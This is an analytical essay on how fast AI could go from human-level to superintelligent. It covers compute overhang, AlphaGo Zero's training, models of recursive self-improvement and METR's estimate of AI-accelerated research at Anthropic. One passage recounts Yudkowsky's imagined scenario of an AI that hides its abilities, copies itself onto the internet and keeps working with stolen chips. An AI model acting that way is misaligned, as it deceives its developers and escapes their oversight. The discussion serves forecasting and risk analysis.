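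His estimate of zero to two years in calendar time allows for an extreme case in which a single training run begins with a method few people take seriously and ends with superintelligence.

His most unusual estimate is for compute. He thinks researchers could train a human-level AGI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects this to take about 2 × 10²² calculations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which are data-centre chips, for a couple of weeks. These figures roughly agree, since ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ calculations a second at full speed and would need a little over three weeks.

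Byrnes bases the estimate on his views about which calculations the brain performs and doesn't defend it in the essay. A common argument for a much more efficient algorithm is that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need far more practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager has already spent roughly two decades learning about the world.

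Byrnes's starting point also makes the gap shorter. He calls a new method impressive only once it does intellectual work that language models can't do, and he agrees that getting that far will be hard. As language models improve, his starting point rises and the gap shrinks further.

### Why he expects the gap to be short

Apart from his belief in a simple core of intelligence, Byrnes's main reason for expecting a small gap is that a brain-like system would not learn by imitation. A language model gets many of its abilities by imitating human text. Imitation takes it quickly to what people already know, but how it could go much further is unclear. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system from becoming superhuman would already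 have stopped it from reaching the human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it.

Critics reply that people also learn most of what they know from other people. A brain-like system that learned this way might slow down near the human level, because it would have no one more capable to learn from.

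Byrnes also sees plenty of room above the human level. Developers could give a system more artificial neurons than a brain has, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in gossip, or let copies share what they have learned.

### Chips that are already waiting

Developers could make many of these improvements immediately if they had enough chips. AI companies have bought millions of chips for language models, and the same chips can run other programs. A stock of unused resources that a new method could exploit at once is called an overhang.

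Suppose an algorithm needs ten chips to do the work of one skilled person. If its discoverers can rent 100,000 chips, they can run 10,000 copies the same day. They can also make each copy think faster, up to a point, by spreading it over more chips. Making the system larger takes longer because they have to retrain it, but with enough chips retraining may take only weeks.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in compute, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms, could give three times as many copies of an AI, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations more ability within a profession. A thousandfold increase would therefore give 27 times as many copies, about twice the speed and 3.6 standard deviations more ability. In a profession of two million people, an AI that started one standard deviation above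 the median would rise from about 300,000th place to about fourth. Greenblatt calls these numbers speculative and bases the ability figure mainly on how language models improved at exams and programming contests.

Besides chips, the developers of a successor to large language models would already have huge data centres, a large pool of trained experts, and about 100,000 papers about the details of the brain to draw on. Byrnes points out that AI went from no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though companies had to build the data centres and train the experts along the way.

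However, the chips' owners already earn money by running language models on them, so the discoverers of a new method would have to outbid existing customers or join a company that owns a data centre. That should be easy if the new system is clearly worth more per chip, and Byrnes expects it to need so few chips that competition for them hardly matters. He thinks the existing stock will be enough to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

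### An inefficient first version

Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient, which implies a longer gap. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

This would use up most of the overhang. If the first useful version already needs 100,000 chips, its developers can't give it a thousand times as many the next day. They will have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

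The wait depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient, which nobody knows very well. The estimates that Epoch AI collected for the initial training of language models range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A thousandfold improvement would take about 73 years at the slowest rate and 15 months at the fastest.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Its central guess for the next year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a thousandfold reduction would take about two years and four months.

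A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that most of the result comes from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. This is a good objection to applying the figure to AI in general. But Greenblatt expects the first version of a new method to rely on compute in the same way, so the faster rate may be right in this case. Small clusters would then lag large ones by a few years at most, which is long enough for the large version to matter.

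### The bottleneck question

Byrnes anticipated a Christiano-style reply that more copies, higher speed and larger size could all come before human-level ability and make up for some other weakness, leaving fewer easy gains for later.

Byrnes answered by asking what would slow progress down. If an ingredient is easy to add and very useful, developers will already have used it, so it won't be the bottleneck. But this can't be true of every ingredient if takeoff is to be gradual. Some problem must be mild enough to let the new method do impressive things, yet serious enough to keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he could not think of one.

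Greenblatt answered that an early system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, although it would already be better than them at some tasks. Researchers would then need time to make it as compute-efficient as the brain. Meanwhile, progress would depend on how fast companies could assemble clusters or, more slowly, on how fast the world could manufacture chips.

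Byrnes expects researchers to find most of the efficiency gains earlier, while hardly anyone is paying attention. He doubts anyone would start a year-long training run when they could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm and finish much sooner. If they got stuck, he says, they could look up how the brain solves the problem. Greenblatt thinks it's possible but unlikely that most of the gains would come that early. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research.

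In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives two reasons why language models are a poor guide here. A brain-like method would not depend on training data, so nobody would have to spend years improving the data. It would also need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster.

The second reason depends on his estimate for compute. If a new method works on ten chips, a small team can try hundreds of variations in a year. If it works only on 100,000 chips, each trial is expensive, so the team can run very few. If his estimate for compute is wrong, his estimates for research and time could therefore both be far too low.

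### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go is a useful test because one general method crossed the whole range of human ability in a well-documented training run. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each board position, the program's neural network produced a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* that predicted the winner. Before each move, the program searched ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The simulations concentrated on moves that had a high *p* or had already led to good positions. The search gave each move a new probability *π*, which usually favoured much stronger moves than *p* did.

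After each game, the training program knew the winner *z* (1 for a win and −1 for a loss). It adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The second is smallest when its move probabilities match those from the search. A better network made the search stronger, and a stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. As Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, each round improved the program by a small amount.

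The first run started with random moves and lasted about three days, during which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. Silver and colleagues report that the program improved smoothly throughout.

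The Elo scale measures strength at Go, and a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. Top professionals typically have ratings of 3,600 to 3,800, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). Greenblatt estimated from the published graph that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. He equates 2,400 with roughly the thousandth-best human, and 4,000 is somewhat better than the best human. By the usual formula, a player rated 4,000 loses about one game in 10,000 to a player rated 2,400. Nobody changed the program during those 25 hours, so the last part of the climb took no research, which fits Byrnes's analogy well.

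Training AlphaGo Zero for 40 hours takes about 2.7 times as much compute as training it for 15. Greenblatt estimates that its skill rose by about 1.9 human standard deviations between those points, which would mean more than four for every tenfold increase in compute. He thinks this overstates the speed, partly because a single run can make progress look faster than it is. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He settles on two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

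On that basis, he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He defines skilled as two standard deviations above the median player and strongly superhuman as three standard deviations above the best human. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase would take about two and a half to four years.

DeepMind didn't have to wait for that growth because it already had the chips. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that the main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 of Google's AI chips for several days, which would have taken a single chip 41 years.

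Wu's program, KataGo, shows how inefficient the early versions were. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after using 1.4 years of processor time instead of 74. The reduction came from several techniques of similar importance. For example, KataGo searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves, so it finished more games with the same compute. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board, which made its mistakes easier to locate.

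As Greenblatt would expect, self-taught Go programs therefore became superhuman using thousands of chips before they could do so with a few dozen. But the research that made this about 50 times more efficient was a small project whose paper had only one author, as Byrnes would expect.

### The width of the human range

Measured in years, computers crossed the human range much more slowly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess took about 49 years. The best program was rated about 800 in 1957 and 2,902 in 2006, when it passed the highest rating any person has ever achieved. AI Impacts (2020) also gives more than 30 years for draughts and about 20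 for the video game StarCraft, where AI had reached only a high professional level. Image classification took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

These figures depend on where the human range begins. A chess beginner has a rating of about 800 and a professional about 2,200. At the average rate of progress from 1957 to 2006, chess programs would take 16 years to cross the professional range alone.

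The decades of progress in game-playing programs include the time programmers spent inventing better methods and waiting for faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of recent progress in chess programs to compute and the rest to better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero's three days include only the time a finished method took to learn on the hardware DeepMind had.

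Chess also gives some support to Greenblatt's view that large machines reach superhuman ability first. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special chess chips, beat the world champion in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the first superhuman program on an ordinary desktop processor in 2005, eight years later.

For Premise 4, the relevant period in Go runs from the first strong program that used the new method to a clearly superhuman one. In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo with a rating of 3,144 beat the European champion. In January 2017, a version with a rating of 4,858 won 60 games out of 60 against top professionals. If the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors had all worked on nothing else for those 15 months, they would have put in about 21 person-years. Both the 15 months and the 21 person-years are within Byrnes's estimates.

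That is good evidence that a gap of this size can be crossed quickly, although Go is a favourable case. A program can play millions of games in a few days, and every game has a clear winner. Someone learning to run a company gets far less practice, and more chips don't make customers respond sooner.

A small gain in ability might also be enough in some fields. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that somebody only slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections can solve certain problems much faster, as Einstein did. But Greenblatt thinks AI progress near the top of the human range has usually been slower than his standard-deviation estimates predict.

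### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded in 2017

Yudkowsky was struck by how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind lost interest in human opponents. His argument for foom had mostly been about AI improving itself, but in Go a better and simpler architecture had produced something similar without any self-improvement. He said he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

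Yudkowsky also thought the result counted against Hanson's expectation that AI would need components from many different companies, because a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a much simpler program. He guessed that Hanson's side might reply that the real world, unlike Go, contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. Yudkowsky doubted this, because people pick up such facts from each other.

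Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computer science already had for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which were also superhuman at particular tasks. Most software problems still require complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He accepted that a team could gain an enormous advantage if it found the last tool needed and could then do nearly every job with a few obvious combinations. But he expected that simple tools would never be enough, so he thought finding another one was little evidence either way.

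AlphaGo Zero showed that a general learning method can go from strong human play to superhuman play in a day or so, which is the kind of gap Premise 4 describes. But it didn't show that the same method could learn to do most jobs. Its successor AlphaZero overtook the strongest chess and shogi programs within hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), but these are also games with exact rules and a clear winner.

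Hanson suggested that the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both capable and broad. Language models are now such systems. The central program that trains them is short, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but the data and software that companies build around it support Hanson's.

### How much depends on the architecture

A unified architecture makes Premise 4 more plausible in two ways. Researchers would have fewer separate parts to improve after the first success, so the remaining research could take little time. A larger or faster version would also be better at everything at once, whereas adding chips to a system made of separate skills might improve only some of them.

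The architecture doesn't determine how many chips the first useful version needs or how many are available. The table covers the same gap of 5.5 standard deviations, from skilled to strongly superhuman, at different rates of improvement. It shows how many chips developers would need to train the strongly superhuman system in the same time as the first useful version if the algorithm didn't improve further.

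| Gain for each tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute needed | Chips needed if the first version used 10 | Chips needed if the first version used 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 380,000 | 3.8 billion |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5,600 | 56 million |
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 240 | 2.4 million |

If the first version used ten chips, a company with a very large data centre could reach superhuman ability at any of these rates, and almost immediately at the faster two. If the first version used 100,000 chips, even the fastest rate would require millions. At the other two rates, the company would have to wait years for better algorithms or more hardware, even though the first version could be just as general as one that used ten chips.

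The date of the discovery matters just as much. If somebody had found Byrnes's algorithm in 1990, when the fastest computers did roughly 10¹⁰ calculations a second, training a human-level system on one of them would have taken more than 60,000 years. People would have used small versions first and larger ones as computers improved, so ability would have risen gradually over decades. The same discovery today could lead to a jump within months, because computers powerful enough to train such a system already exist.

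An overhang can also speed up a system that has no general algorithm at its core. For example, if a brain emulation needed only ten chips, engineers could run thousands of copies at once. Most of Premise 4 therefore depends on how efficient the first useful version is and how much hardware is already available to run it.

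## AI that improves AI: a route to rapid gains under either architecture

Even a wide gap between the first useful AI and a superhuman one could close quickly if AI did most of the research. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps make better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Either language models or a collection of specialised programs could start this loop without a newly discovered algorithm.

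### A simple model of the loop

Let *R* be the total research accumulated so far, and suppose that AI ability equals *R*^*r*. The exponent *r* describes how well research pays. Each doubling of *R* multiplies ability by 2^*r*, which is about 1.7 if *r* is 0.8 and about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2. If AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its ability, then in suitable units of time

d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*r*.

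Dividing by *R* gives the growth rate, *R*^(*r*−1). If *r* is 1, this rate is constant and *R* doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *r* = 1.2, every doubling of *R* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time.

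| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Sixth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the infinitely many doublings take a total of 7.7 years, so the formula predicts infinite research on a particular date, which can't happen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this hyperbolic growth and notes that frictions normally bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. Nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

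The path at *r* = 1.2 contains no jump. Each doubling is only a little quicker than the one before, so someone who tracked the doublings could forecast the next one well. Checking only once a year would leave them much more surprised, because there is one doubling in the first year and about six in the seventh.

The model also has no term for architecture. If ability consists of 100 unrelated skills and AI has to divide its research equally among them, each skill gets a hundredth of it. This slows the loop by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. A unified architecture might make research more productive, since one good idea could improve every skill at once, but we still wouldn't know whether *r* is above or below 1.

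Estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it at roughly 1.2 for AI software in 2025, but thought it could be below 1.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago pile is also a model of feedback. When an atom in a pile splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If the factor is 0.999, a burst of 1,000 splits dies out almost completely within 10,000 rounds. If the factor is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the same burst leads to about 22 million splits in the 10,000th round, and the reaction keeps growing until something stops it.

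However, the pile's power doesn't jump when the factor passes 1. At a factor of 1.001, the power takes nearly 700 rounds to double. Some neutrons also emerge only after a delay. This slowed the Chicago pile so much that its power doubled about every two minutes, and Fermi's team could easily control it. Power keeps growing if the factor stays above 1, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes.

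In AI research, unlike in this example, people keep adding research of their own, much as an outside source can keep feeding neutrons into a pile, so progress continues even when the factor is below 1. With a factor of 0.5, feedback doubles the effect of human work, and with a factor of 0.9 it multiplies the effect by ten. If the factor rises gradually, developers should see large accelerations before the loop can sustain itself.

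Christiano similarly argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered in Yudkowsky and Christiano with an imagined scenario. A company first uses an AI to help with a dozen other experiments. The next generation works on itself and gets substantially better at building AI. Its excited developers give it ten times as many chips, and it produces something deeply general, which hides its abilities, copies itself onto the internet and continues its research with stolen chips.

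The first AI in this story is a mediocre self-improver, as Christiano expects, but its successors take over before it has much effect on the world. Feedback is only part of the reason, because the extra chips would speed up progress by themselves, and the change from shallow to deep generality resembles the discovery of a missing algorithm. If neither happened, the successors would have to improve quickly enough through research alone. Whether they could depends on *r* and on how long each generation takes to build.

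### Services that improve one another

AI made up of separate skills can also be used to improve AI. In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Drexler describes separate AI services that interpret requests, suggest designs, and develop, test and upgrade systems. Different services handle learning a task and performing it. Drexler argues that together these services can do everything useful that people expect from an AI that rewrites itself, including building new AI agents. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report, says that the proposal removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement.

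A small example shows why this works. Suppose one program writes training software and another designs experiments, with abilities *x* and *y*. Each improves at a rate equal to the other's ability:

d*x*/d*t* = *y* and d*y*/d*t* = *x*.

If *x* and *y* both start at 1, they grow exponentially and reach about 22,000 after ten units of time, although neither program changes itself. If people design the experiments instead, at a constant speed, *y* stays at 1 and *x* reaches only 11. As in Amdahl's law, one slow step can limit the speed of the whole loop, so a collection of services needs to speed up every important step.

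McCluskey was tempted to think that a unified agent would be more visionary and more eager to improve than a set of services. People would also have to check how the services divided up a big project, which might delay it by hours or months. Another critic whom Hanson quotes expects agents to overtake services because agents will have more efficient internal structures and try harder to improve themselves. These are reasons to expect a unified system to have a faster improvement loop, but they don't show that services would lack one. A slower loop that starts several years earlier could still get further.

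### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of progress more generally in 2014. On his account, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals

optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises thirtyfold while the work gets ten times harder, the system improves three times as fast. If effort stays the same and the work gets ten times easier, it improves ten times as fast.

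Byrnes uses this ratio in *Foom & Doom 1* to explain how he differs from people who expect language models to lead quickly to superintelligence. In his account, they think that AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that automated research will increase the effort faster than the difficulty grows. He expects AI to become easy to improve once researchers have the right algorithm, which would make takeoff sharp without any increase in effort.

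Byrnes agrees that AI would start doing excellent AI research at some point, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He also thinks Yudkowsky has historically put too much weight on self-improvement. An AI that good at research would already have competence that carries over to every other field, so the most important change would have happened before self-improvement began.

His route to a sharp takeoff needs all four premises of the argument from one algorithm, while the feedback route needs only effort that grows faster than difficulty. Evidence against a missing algorithm therefore shouldn't reassure us about feedback, nor does evidence of feedback show that an algorithm is missing.

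### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model shows how quickly feedback could raise AI capability without a jump. It measures progress in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson assumed that AI ability rises smoothly with effective compute, and defined AGI to include either one system or many working together.

His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His median forecast was that crossing this gap would take three years, which requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. Spending on chips and research would provide some of this growth, and AI that did part of the research would provide more. In his simulations, automation made AI cross the gap about 2.5 times as fast.

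Davidson's forecast was very uncertain, with a 10% chance that the period would last less than three months and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten years. He expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so the period was longer when he measured it from the automation of 20% of AI research. Measured that way, the chance that it would last less than three years fell from 50% to 30%.

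Davidson expected superintelligence to follow so soon after AGI mainly because training an AI takes far more compute than running one. In one rough calculation, the chips that had trained the first AGI could run 100 million copies of it to work on AI software. If doubling the efficiency of that software would take one researcher four million years, the copies could do it in about two weeks if they divided the work perfectly, but Davidson allowed about a month.

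Davidson assumed a smooth relationship between compute and ability, so his model can't be used to predict whether a jump will happen. It does show that three years or less would be plausible without one. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in four years, even without accelerating.

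### How much compute limits automated research

Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a company that suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers would soon run short of chips. Davidson represented this with the same kind of formula that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy. If research labour *L* and compute for experiments *K* count equally, the speed of software progress is

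(½ *L*^*ρ* + ½ *K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The parameter *ρ* measures how well labour can replace compute, and more negative values mean a worse bottleneck. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula approaches the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows how much faster software would progress with more labour and the same compute.

| Increase in research labour | *ρ* close to 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
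| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 times | 4 times |

Davidson's 2023 model used a value of −0.5, based on other parts of the economy. At that value, even unlimited labour would make software progress only four times as fast until companies got more chips. In 2025 Davidson argued that the right value for AI software is probably closer to zero, partly because researchers can learn a lot from small experiments.

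Better researchers can also get more from each chip. If an AI chooses experiments well enough to reach a result with half the compute, the effect is the same as doubling *K*. The limit at *ρ* = −0.5 would then rise from four to eight. Compute still limits progress, but AI can raise that limit by getting better at research as well as by doing more of it.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Until recently, people had only theoretical models to use in arguments about the loop. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although it thought other causes had mattered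 more in late 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so outsiders have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

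If AI did double overall progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed, by a wide margin. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by six, so effective compute grows 24-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 24² = 576-fold. If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 144, which is about 2.8 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gets a similar 2.5 to 3.

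Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour. With *ρ* close to zero, tripling the pace of software progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up for themselves, of about 12 times. Cotra compares the tenfold increase to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day outside, which is much more useful than hiring nine more people.

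With *ρ* = −0.5, the same tripling would take about 42 times as much labour. Anthropic made a similar estimate in spring 2026, when its staff reported working about four times as fast and the company thought that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times that speedup. Either the compute bottleneck is milder than Anthropic assumed, or AI explains less of the doubling than METR thinks.

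METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of speed doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because the labour AI adds to what people were already doing could speed up research for a while even if the loop eventually fades.

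For example, suppose AI cuts the time in which accumulated research doubles from 12 months to six. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 5.2 months. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 6.9 months, and after five doublings, or a little over three years, the doubling time is back to 12 months. The two cases eventually diverge widely, but after the first year they are less than two months apart. METR's range of uncertainty is far too wide to distinguish them.

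### Acceleration or a jump

A jump would put one model far above the trend, while feedback should make the trend itself steeper. Anthropic's public models fit both descriptions fairly well. On the company's index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old rate of about 16 points a year, that gain should take six months, so Mythos was about four months early, a small jump compared with o1's 16-month lead in 2024.

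Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, returned to the earlier trend. If there was a jump at Mythos, it is therefore poor evidence that AI was speeding up AI development.

The later internal models, which Mowshowitz cites against a single step at Mythos, are better evidence because they kept improving at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that it also fits a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, AI contributed less than METR's headline figure suggests.

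nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of comments, added a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company sped up once, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

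This explanation fits the public data well and requires no feedback. It is partly compatible with METR's account, in which other causes mattered more at first and AI sustained the pace later, but the evidence for AI's later role is secret. A further acceleration at Anthropic, or a second one at OpenAI, would be hard to explain as a late arrival of reasoning models.

It is also unclear when the change began. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though Anthropic had judged that they hadn't. A large jump would probably have been easier to date.

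### Measuring research skill

A more direct test is whether AI can decide what research to do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. This kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

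At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. If its efficiency advantage also held in large experiments, it would help ease the compute bottleneck.

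Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. The yearly gain therefore rose from about 1.8-fold to 16-fold. The newer models lie close to a steady exponential trend, so the result looks like an acceleration rather than a jump.

But the acceleration disappears when AI is scored on the quality of its final results, regardless of the compute used. By that measure, Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's performance relative to the experts had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. One possible reason is that results improve more slowly as an attempt goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on a small improvement, a model that works only slightly better can reach the expert's final result in half the time. A steady rise in quality can therefore produce an accelerating rise in efficiency.

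The choice of score strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The model's probability that better research judgement alone could cause runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. The problems they used also had quick feedback and results that were easy to check.

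Their test also gave every researcher a fixed problem, so it didn't measure the ability to choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. AI may therefore speed up experiments long before it can judge which questions are worth testing.

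Both sets of measurements, like AI's recent discoveries in mathematics, count against Byrnes's view that language models are ordinary research tools, but they don't refute his belief that another algorithm would be much better.

### Whether the gains spread to other fields

AI can improve AI under either architecture, but a superintelligence has to be good at far more than AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence. Reed argues that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise, and that AI companies lack the means to let it practise most things. One supplier of training tasks describes an engineer spending a week on a task that corrects a single weakness in a leading model. Reed sees little sign that automated AI research would suddenly make this piecemeal work unnecessary.

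Programming was an easy case because the internet contains the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model can learn to write well about negotiation without learning to negotiate, and a more efficient learning algorithm doesn't help without relevant examples.

Simulations might supply the missing practice, but somebody has to check that they match the world. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming benchmark. The problem is worse in business or politics, where success depends on how millions of people respond to something new, and there are no responses to check against until somebody tries it. An AI that improved itself in a sealed data centre could therefore get excellent scores on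 its own tests without becoming much better at real-world tasks.

The obvious reply is that AI could learn on the job. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. If AI research produced an equally general learner, such a system wouldn't need separate training for each field. It could be deployed knowing little about business and learn quickly from experience.

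Reed answers that researchers can't tell which learning algorithm is best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is weaker than the rest of his argument. Companies already have thousands of games, programming tasks and mathematical problems, and they could test how quickly an algorithm learns tasks that are new to it. Whether speed at those would carry over to negotiation is an open question that depends on the architecture. It probably would if one algorithm produces most of the ability in every field, but it might not if each field needs its own mechanisms.

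Even a unified learner would need some experience of the world. If an AI needed 1,000 real negotiations to become an expert, and each took a month, one copy would need about 83 years. A learner ten times as efficient would need a little over eight, and 100 copies of it that shared their experience could finish in a month, but the company would still have to find 100 people willing to negotiate with an AI. Reed's argument is therefore good evidence against superintelligence emerging in complete isolation, but much weaker evidence against rapid progress once companies use the AI widely.

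Recent achievements fit his expectations so far. Genewein and colleagues list eight kinds of work that leading AI systems have done at high cost, from reaching an important result about fluid flow to finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Seven of the eight are in mathematics, software or chip design, where computers can check much of the work. AI research is mostly software work, and computers can measure many of its results, so it could speed up a great deal before law, management or diplomacy do.
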